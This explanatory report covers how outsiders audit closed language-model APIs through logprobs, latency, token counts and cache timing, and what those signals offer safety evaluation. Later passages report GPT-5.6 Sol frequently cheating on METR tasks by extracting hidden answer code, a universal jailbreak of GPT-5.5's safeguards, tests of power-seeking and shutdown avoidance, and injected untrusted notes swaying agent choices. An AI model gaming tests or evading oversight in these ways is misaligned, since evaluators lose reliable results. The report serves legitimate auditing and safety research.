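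The researchers first measured how often the reference's answers differed from its own earlier ones, then checked whether the reseller's answers differed significantly more often. They tested 16 models from eight families and detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price range, with no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. New tests in September 2026 also produced no false alarms in 28 honest comparisons.

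KBF was also compared with other methods on services that ran the right model with ordinary differences in system prompt, temperature or added documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials, whereas model equality testing flagged 29. Those flags were not necessarily wrong, because model equality testing looks for any difference in behaviour, and a new system prompt does change the distribution of answers. KBF tests for a different underlying model and tolerates ordinary differences in how a service runs it.

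*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows how hard it is to distinguish a substituted model from the same model with different settings. Its method flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases where only the reasoning effort had changed.

In a field test of six resale platforms, Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Repeated runs of the reference for Claude Opus 4.6 gave different answers on 4.3% of the questions, while one reseller's answers differed from the reference's on 47.9%. Two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. The researchers didn't determine the causes. Their references for the two Claude models were the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, not Anthropic's own API, so the results depend on those clouds having served the models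 faithfully.

### Seventeen services and 187 papers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 unofficial resale services, which it calls "shadow APIs", were used in 187 academic papers. These services sell access to closed models, including in regions where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't disclose how they obtain the answers.

The researchers started with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of those services, found more projects and services, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. The 187 papers are those whose code contained a shadow API's address by December 2025. The researchers did not show that any particular paper had wrong results.

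They also tested only three of the 17 services, with eight models each. They used LLMmap, which identifies models by their answers to a fixed set of questions, and found that 11 of the 24 endpoints appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

The number of real substitutions is uncertain. In the researchers' own controlled test, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services, but the test included just three honest configurations. Fang and colleagues found that it flagged five of 16. In four of the 11 mismatches, the apparent substitute was a newer or larger model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to do this, so some of these results may be errors.

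The benchmark results are strong evidence that something was wrong, even if a substituted model was not always the cause. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have used the right model with a setting or fault that lowered its accuracy, or LLMmap may have missed a substitution.

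### How much logprobs still add

The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Possible on a closed model? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | Only if the service returns them | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| B3IT | Very low temperature, visible first token | Only if the service allows this | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Model equality testing | Repeated answers | Yes | Under $1 per audit of a Llama endpoint |
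| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | No | Not given |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the model | No | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing time |
| KBF | The developer's endpoint | Yes | $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra, after setup |

Logprobs now add little to the monitoring of a service that also offers low temperatures. They make monitoring slightly more accurate, but B3IT works almost as well without them for about $2 more a year. Before B3IT, monitoring cost cents with logprobs and hundreds of dollars without them.

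GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models don't offer logprobs or low temperatures, so neither method works on them. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because the customer can't see the first token the model writes. The B3IT researchers had to exclude two endpoints for this reason.

KBF still works on such models, but at $0.67 an audit, checking GPT-6 Astra hourly would cost about $5,900 a year, compared with about $35 for weekly checks. KBF also tolerates ordinary differences, so it is poor at detecting small updates. Logprobs would let auditors detect small changes in these models cheaply and continuously, which no tested alternative does.

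### What an alarm leaves open

None of these alarms identifies the cause of a change, because new weights, a new system prompt and different chips can all shift the logprobs. Sometimes another signal narrows the possibilities. On one endpoint in the logprob study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

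Token counts can reveal added instructions when the tokenizer is public. In *AgentProv* (2026), nine of 75 open-weight endpoints reported more input tokens than the auditor's message and the standard formatting required. The largest excess was 25 tokens, enough for a short instruction, but five of the nine had only one extra token.

The size of a statistical difference is also a poor measure of its effect on users. Logprob tracking can detect the loss of one weight in 1,024, which customers might never notice. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether changes in likelihood could predict which programming tasks a model would start failing after an update. On the new model's answers, the predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.80 for five updates, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor who needs to know what got worse has to test the model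 on the tasks directly.

$S$ also doesn't show whether an update made a model safer, because an update that makes it refuse dangerous requests more often could produce the same value as one that makes it refuse them less often. Even a direct safety test can mislead if the service doesn't faithfully reproduce the original model. Under one jailbreak attack, Zhang and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google and about 0.67 at the resellers, so an evaluator who used a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

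## Latency: inferring design and size from response times

Customers can time a model's answers even when it returns little other metadata, as with Claude and GPT-6 Astra. But response time depends on much more than the model, and an outsider usually can't separate the causes.

### Prefill time and output speed

With a long prompt, prefill takes up most of the time to first token (TTFT). Output speed, the number of tokens generated per second after the first token, depends on decode.

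Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the hardware. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, models a service that runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips spend most of their time on arithmetic during prefill, but during decode they spend most of it moving data, because each decode step reads the model's weights from memory again.

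Services generate tokens for many users at once, in a batch, so that one such reading serves them all. Larger batches slow down each user's answer. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, 1,000 output tokens take about 1.3 seconds when a rack serves 869 users at once, and 3.0 seconds when it serves 2,000. An outsider who saw the speed fall by more than half might wrongly conclude that the provider had switched to a larger model.

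Many other factors affect the two measurements:

| Factor | Time to first token | Output speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Adds the journey there and back | Can bunch tokens together, with little effect on the average |
| Queueing | Adds a wait before prefill | Little effect once the answer has started |
| Routing | Depends on how busy and how far away the server is | Depends on the server's chips and load |
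| Prompt caching | Skips prefill for the repeated part | Little effect |
| Hardware | Faster arithmetic shortens prefill | Faster memory and connections between chips help most |
| Batch size | Other prompts compete for the same chips | Larger batches slow each answer |
| Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check | Little effect | Can double or triple the speed |

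The stages can also overlap. While the chips wait for data during decode, many services use the idle arithmetic capacity to start on other customers' prompts.

### Epoch AI's long-context study

With full attention, the model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a four-token prompt needs 10 comparisons (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) and an eight-token prompt needs 36. Doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons but only doubles the rest of the computation.

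In a 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Prices had suggested that the two companies' models differ, because OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

The researchers sent prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, made mostly of text from old books, and asked for a one-word answer with reasoning switched off. They sent one prompt of each length per round, in random order, so that a busy period would not affect only the long prompts. They then fitted a curve to the times for each model:

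$$\text{TTFT} = a + bx + cx^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt length in millions of tokens, $a$ is a fixed delay in seconds, $b$ measures the work that grows in proportion to the length, and $c$ measures the curvature.

| Model | Lengths tested | Repetitions | a | b | c | 95% interval for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 | 8 | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
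| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 6 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

(The intervals come from a closely related fit that also limits the effect of outliers.)

Both GPT models have clear curvature, and Sonnet 5 has almost none. For Opus 5, the interval includes both zero and Terra's value, and the estimate changes from 1.58 to −0.22 if the calculation ignores differences between rounds. Epoch AI's main text describes Opus 5 as consistent with linear scaling, but the appendix more accurately calls the result inconclusive.

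The fitted curves show why a single measurement would not be enough:

| Model | 425,000 tokens | 850,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5 s | 11.2 s | 2.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0 s | 11.5 s | 1.9 times |

At 850,000 tokens, the two models take almost the same time, so an auditor who tested only that length would see no difference. At 425,000 tokens, Terra is a quarter faster. The auditor can distinguish the models only by how the time grows with prompt length. Lengthening a prompt by 10,000 tokens adds about 0.07 seconds to Terra's time at 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. For Sonnet 5, it adds about 0.13 seconds at either length.

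Delays in the service could distort these curves, so the researchers fitted them under three assumptions about noise. The main fit gives unusually slow requests less weight. The second assumes that every request has some extra delay, and the third assumes that only some do. All three fits showed similar curvature for Terra and Sol, and little or none for Sonnet 5.

Early measurements of Claude varied widely, but the researchers reduced this noise by starting every prompt with the same short passage, which the service could cache. At 250,000 tokens, the typical deviation for Sonnet 5 fell from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds. One possible reason is that the service then sent the requests to the same servers more consistently.

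Epoch AI later measured three newer OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra also has clear curvature, with $c$ at 11.6 and an interval of 8.6 to 16.2. GPT-6 Sol closely follows GPT-5.6 Sol, but its successor behaves differently:

| Fitted value | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| TTFT at about 50,000 tokens | 1.32 s | 2.34 s |
| TTFT at about 850,000 tokens | 17.43 s | 15.14 s |
| Curvature, c | 11.70 | 4.77 |

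The curvature $c$ fell by 59%, while the published values imply that $b$ rose from about 9.6 to 11.7 and $a$ from about 0.8 to 1.7 seconds. Faster chips alone don't explain this change, because they would normally have lowered $b$ as well as $c$.

### From the curve to the design

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic probably handle attention very differently. Several known designs would produce a nearly straight line. The open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention, which reduces the quadratic term to a quarter. In other models, each token attends only to a selection of earlier tokens or to a fixed number of recent ones. Even if Claude does use one of these designs, the curve doesn't show which.

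The way a company serves its model could also produce this curve. Suppose a service spreads a prompt over twice as many chips when the prompt is twice as long. With full attention, the attention work quadruples but takes only twice as long, so the curve looks straight.

The opposite error is also possible. Long prompts need more memory, so they may wait longer for free chips. All three of Epoch AI's noise models assume that extra delays are about the same at every prompt length. If delays grew faster than prompt length, the fit would include them in the model's curvature. OpenAI could also send requests above its 272,000-token price threshold to different hardware. The researchers tested Terra and Sol at 250,000 and 275,000 tokens, which should reveal a sudden jump at the threshold but not a gradual change in how OpenAI handles longer requests.

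The number of parameters also matters, because curvature is visible only relative to the rest of the processing time. In an invented example, a model takes 5 seconds of ordinary processing and 8 seconds of attention to process one million tokens. A second model has the same attention design but four times as many parameters in use, and runs on four times as many chips. Its ordinary processing still takes 5 seconds, but its attention takes only 2. An outsider might conclude that three quarters of the second model's full-attention layers had been replaced, when none had been.

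The pattern across several GPT models makes a difference in design plausible, and the companies' products are consistent with one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, supports a million tokens by default with the Claude 5 models, while OpenAI's Codex normally shortens a conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens. But a company could make either choice for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's explanation is much less certain than its measurements, because it cites no confirmation from OpenAI or Anthropic and didn't run the same test on a hosted open model whose attention design is public. NightVision tests a timing method on open models, but on hardware the researchers controlled.

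### Model size from speed and price

Outsiders have also used output speed and price to estimate how many parameters a closed model has. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Both estimates are much smaller than the 1.8 trillion Erdil took GPT-4 to have.

At the time, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run on Nvidia chips at $3 an hour. With a plausible profit margin, GPT-4o's speed and price matched those of a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Erdil warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two.

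The estimate for Claude depended even more on the assumed margin. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million tokens. Erdil estimated that a very well optimised service might have run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He chose a much smaller size for Claude partly because Anthropic probably charged well above its costs. If Anthropic charged close to its costs, the same evidence would fit a model more than four times as large.

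Erdil set out the reasoning behind such estimates more fully in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025). In a simple version for short prompts, the time per output token is

$$t = t_{\text{comm}}(n) + \max\left(\frac{pN}{nB},\ \frac{2Nk}{nC}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes needed to store each one, $n$ the number of chips and $k$ the batch size. $B$ is how fast a chip reads its memory, and $C$ is how fast it does arithmetic. The first term is the time the chips take to exchange results. Adding chips shortens the reading and the arithmetic but lengthens the exchange, so there is a maximum speed however much the provider spends.

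For standard (dense) models, which use all their parameters for every token, this leads to a rule of thumb that speed falls with the square root of size:

$$\text{speed} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions were consistent with the speeds of leading providers on Nvidia chips.

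The rule is less reliable in reverse, because inferring size from speed squares any error in the speed. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost. An outsider who didn't know about it would estimate about 98 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. Storing the weights of Llama 3 70B in 4 bits instead of 16 raises its speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second, which would make it look like a model with 32 billion parameters.

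Speed is an even weaker guide to the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, has a maximum speed of 215 tokens per second, while Llama 3 70B, a dense model about a tenth of the size, reaches 189.

Throughput calculated from theory can be wrong even when the model and hardware are known. Epoch AI checked its 2026 calculations against 111 benchmark runs of the open model Kimi K2.5. After adjusting for the inefficiencies it found, it lowered its estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. An outsider has no such runs to check against for a closed model.

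OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 2024 estimates remain unconfirmed. The GPT-4 figure behind them is also unofficial. Erdil (2025) takes GPT-4's design from a report by the analysts Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong.

### Model size from memorised text

Newer size estimates avoid assumptions about hardware and profit margins by testing how much a model has memorised. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and calibrated the scores on 93 open models. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points.

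When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimate. The estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (interval 1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

The method can underestimate the size of cautious models, because a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that lacks the knowledge. With reasoning off, the estimate falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

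The results also depend heavily on the scoring. Li's first version estimated 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a re-analysis of that version, found that the code had set negative scores to zero, contrary to Li's description. It also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version removes 89 questions and no longer penalises wrong answers.

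*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a model's minimum size, based on how well it predicts the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. On 19 dense open models, every cross-validated estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić then halved the estimates to get cautious minimums, and also compared each model directly with dense models of known size.

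On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, none of the resulting minimums exceeded the true size, but some were far below it. For one model with a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion. The minimums for closed models include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

GPT-4o is one of the few closed models for which all these approaches give a figure:

| Source | Evidence | Parameters of GPT-4o |
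|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Speed and price | About 200 billion, possibly off by a factor of two |
| Li, first version | Factual questions | 720 billion |
| Li, revised version | Factual questions | About 390 billion, calculated from its score of 65.4%, with an interval of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Nikolić | Famous texts | At least 111 billion |

The figures may be compatible, but together they allow for anything from just over a hundred billion parameters to about a trillion. Speed depends mainly on the number of parameters a model uses for each token, while Li found that factual knowledge follows the total number more closely. A large gap between a speed-based estimate and a knowledge-based one could therefore mean that the model is a mixture of experts, or that one of the estimates is wrong.

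Li's estimate for Grok 4 is 2.0 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. This can be roughly checked against a public statement by Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for Grok 4. Li's interval contains that figure, but it is so wide that this is weak support for the method.

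### Auditing prompt caches

Timing is more reliable when an auditor compares two kinds of request to the same service, because both run on the same hardware under similar traffic. Gu, Li and colleagues used such a comparison in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) to find out which providers reused stored prompts and whether they shared the stored results between customers.

The researchers compared response times for new random prompts with times for prompts whose beginning they had already sent. They sent the earlier prompts from the same account, another account in the same organisation, or an unrelated account. If a service doesn't cache prompts, the two sets of times should look the same. If responses are faster even when the earlier prompt came from an unrelated account, customers share a cache, so one customer might be able to find out that another had recently sent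 a particular text.

In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 providers for prompt caching. Each test compared 250 response times for prompts that could have been cached with 250 for new prompts, and testing a chat model cost at most $8.44. Single timings were often ambiguous, but the researchers reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation.

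Unlike the size estimates, some of these results can be checked against providers' documentation or usage records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation said that their chat models shared caches only within an organisation, and the audit found the same. But it couldn't detect any difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though usage records confirmed that the service had reused stored prompts. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a provider has no cache, and where a usage record lists cached tokens, it can be better evidence than response times.

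The audit also revealed part of the design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI hadn't disclosed whether each token in this model draws on the whole text or only on the tokens before it. The model responded faster when a prompt had the same beginning as an earlier one but a different ending. Stored computation for the shared beginning can be reused exactly only if it doesn't depend on what follows. Gu and colleagues concluded that, assuming the model is a transformer, it is a decoder-only transformer, the design used for almost all chat models. This inference needs fewer assumptions than one from a speed or a curve, because the design determines whether the reuse can happen, not just how long it takes.

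The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding service.

Giving each user a separate cache protects customers' prompts, but an auditor can still infer the model's design by timing repeated requests from one account. To hide the design too, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay cached answers until they were as slow as new ones. With a delay, the provider would still save computing time, but customers would lose the faster responses.

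## What safety evaluation gains from these signals

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. The case for leaving serving metadata available to outside evaluators has four premises:

1. A safety result holds for one particular system.
2. Outsiders can't always rely on the provider to say when that system has changed.
3. The signals detect changes with usable error rates.
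4. Knowing a model's size or design improves a judgment about its safety.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether an old result still applies. Premise 4 matters for measuring width, depth or parameter count, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### One result, one system

A safety test examines a system that includes hidden instructions, filters and settings as well as the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it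 received had a configuration issue. Its finding therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

Metadata would not have closed this gap. A filter that checks the finished text can block an answer without affecting the model's logprobs, so the institute would have had to repeat its attacks.

Some results carry over between versions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants, and found no instance of it. One model was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which was unavailable for one comparison, so the researchers used the released version instead. They expected this to make little difference because the two had given very similar results on related measures. An evaluator who has not compared two versions lacks that basis for treating them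 as equivalent.

### Grok and Claude in 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on X about baseball and video games. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee had changed the bot's instructions at 3:15 a.m. on a Wednesday, and that xAI explained this nearly two days later. In February, an employee had, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, told Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. In July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours, and the bot posted antisemitic replies.

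New instructions can shift the logprobs of almost any answer and raise the input token count, but Grok's replies on X are ordinary posts that include neither logprobs nor token counts. xAI returned logprobs through its API in 2025, but an auditor watching the API would have missed the changes if they affected only the bot, as xAI's July statement suggests.

The public noticed the May and July changes to Grok without any detector because the answers were conspicuous. Metadata could have helped more in February, when Grok was given a new rule about Musk and Trump. Someone asking about cooking would have had no reason to suspect the rule, but it could still have changed the logprobs of the answer.

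After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions for public review, but this didn't prevent the July incident. Published instructions are evidence of what a company intends to run, and outsiders need other evidence that the company is actually running them.

Anthropic's faults were harder to notice. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes the company's dates for two of them. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. In the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to a full explanation on 17 September,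 six weeks after the first bug appeared.

A provider can fail to report a change because it doesn't know about it, as happened at Anthropic. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

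Logprob tracking was impossible on these models because Anthropic's API returned no logprobs. Even with them, hourly checks would probably have failed. Suppose each faulty answer shifts the logprobs by 1.0:

| Share of requests affected | Chance that 24 hourly checks include a faulty answer | Shift in the average logprob |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 0.01 |
| 16%, if it lasted all day | 98% | 0.16 |

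Both shifts are far below the threshold of 1.0 that Chauvin and colleagues required before reporting a change in their field study. Their method looks for lasting changes that affect every request. To catch a fault in 1% of requests, an auditor would do better to send 1,000 requests at once and look for about ten odd responses. That would cost less than two cents at the GPT-4.1 prices in their cost estimate.

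Metadata could also help outsiders test a company's assurances. Anthropic said it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Customers with access to logprobs could check this by comparing busy and quiet hours, whereas a few disappointing answers wouldn't be enough. The comparison would have to allow for the small rounding differences that larger batches cause.

### Error rates good enough for a warning

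Where a service returns logprobs or allows very low temperatures, the published methods detect changes accurately and cheaply enough for evaluators to use them to decide when to repeat a safety test. In the logprob field study, suspected changes averaged less than one per endpoint per year, so an evaluator could repeat a modest test after each alarm, even if some were false. Missed changes are a greater problem than false alarms because the evaluator would keep relying on an outdated result.

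The premise fails for GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models, where evaluators have only the costlier and less sensitive comparison of answers.

### Does size matter for safety?

The clearest reason to want a model's size is legal. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra safety duties, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for training computation is

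$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion such parameters would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Outsiders rarely know $D$, and their estimates of $N$ are rough. If the true parameter count could be three times higher or lower, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 6 trillion to 50 trillion tokens. Developers also spend computation on reinforcement learning, which leaves the parameter count unchanged. An outside estimate could suggest that a regulator should ask questions, but the developer's records would have to answer them.

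Size is also a poor substitute for testing what a model does. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a person. The result depended on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer:

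| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A parameter count would not have settled how to treat cheating, and it would not have helped with Grok, whose harmful behaviour xAI traced to a few lines of instructions.

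Evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for deception or harmful plans. This works much less well if the model's design lets it reason at length without writing anything down. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their models. According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, all four confirmed that their designs don't allow long step-by-step reasoning outside the chain of thought.

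Metadata can't replace that confirmation. The timing method described earlier misjudged the depth of open models by 25% or more on average, and knowing the number of layers would not show whether a model can send its intermediate results through them repeatedly. A behavioural test is more useful. According to the same summary, models that answered mathematics benchmarks without written reasoning were about one and a half to two years behind models that used it.

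### Estimating rare answers

Logprobs can also be part of a safety test. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer to a request with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The chance that an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers never sees it is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.990$$

If a model gives a particular answer to a request once in 100,000 times, an evaluator would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if users sent the request a million times, they would get that answer about ten times. If the evaluator can instead have the model score that exact answer, a single calculation gives its probability without all that sampling. The tokens' logprobs will add up to about −11.5, and $e^{-11.5}$ is about 1 in 100,000.

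The advantage over sampling grows as the answer becomes rarer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that $n$ samples give almost no information about probabilities far below $1/n$. For example, a thousand harmless answers can't show whether the probability of a harmful one is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Real users send many different requests, some of them much more likely to produce harm than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of the worst request in a large collection from a small sample. They found that if $Q(n)$ is the probability of the harmful answer for the riskiest of $n$ requests, it roughly follows

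$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $A$ and $k$ come from the ten riskiest requests in the sample. With invented numbers, the forecast looks like this:

| Number of requests | Probability for the riskiest one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

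Each exponent is two thirds of the one above it. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 requests would have seen none that produced the harmful answer more than once in 10,000 attempts, but among 100,000 requests, the worst would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance, and these were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

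Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. When the researchers looked for useful answers in any wording, they had to return to sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. On those data, their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, but attackers change their requests when one fails.

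Outsiders can rarely do this with a customer account. Jones and colleagues could score any text they chose, but OpenAI's chat API scores only what the model writes and the top alternatives, so a rare harmful answer may never appear. If the model's reasoning is hidden, an evaluator would also have to average over many possible chains of thought, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it.

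### Near misses and familiar test questions

A model that chooses a safe action with 51% probability gives the same answer at temperature zero as one that chooses it with 99%. Only the probability shows how close the first came to the unsafe choice. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities in multiple-choice tests of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice over thousands of system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They caution that multiple-choice answers might not match the model's behaviour in open-ended situations.

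Logprobs can also detect an influence that doesn't change the answer. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open models tasks such as choosing the recipient of an email, then added a note that pointed to a different choice. Even when they labelled the note untrusted, it lowered the score of the correct choice by 1.098 on average. For a one-token choice, that would cut its odds to a third. Labelling the same note trusted lowered the score by 2.079, but the two labels led to different actions in only 5.4% of cases. For two closed models, the researchers tried a substitute that used only their choices. It distinguished high from low scores on GPT-4o-mini but not on GPT-4o.

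Evaluators could also use logprobs to find out whether a model saw a test during training, which would make its score misleading. A model that did may give the published wording of a question a higher probability than a paraphrase that seems equally natural. This is weak evidence, because the published wording might be more conventional. The order of the questions can give stronger evidence if it is arbitrary. An evaluator could compare the probability of the test in its published order with its probability in 99 random orders. If the model never saw the test, the published order should have about a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. Like the rare-answer estimate, this requires a service that scores text supplied by the evaluator.

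### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that analyzing inputs and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so any sample can miss rare failures and deliberately planted triggers. An auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped a harmful answer. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

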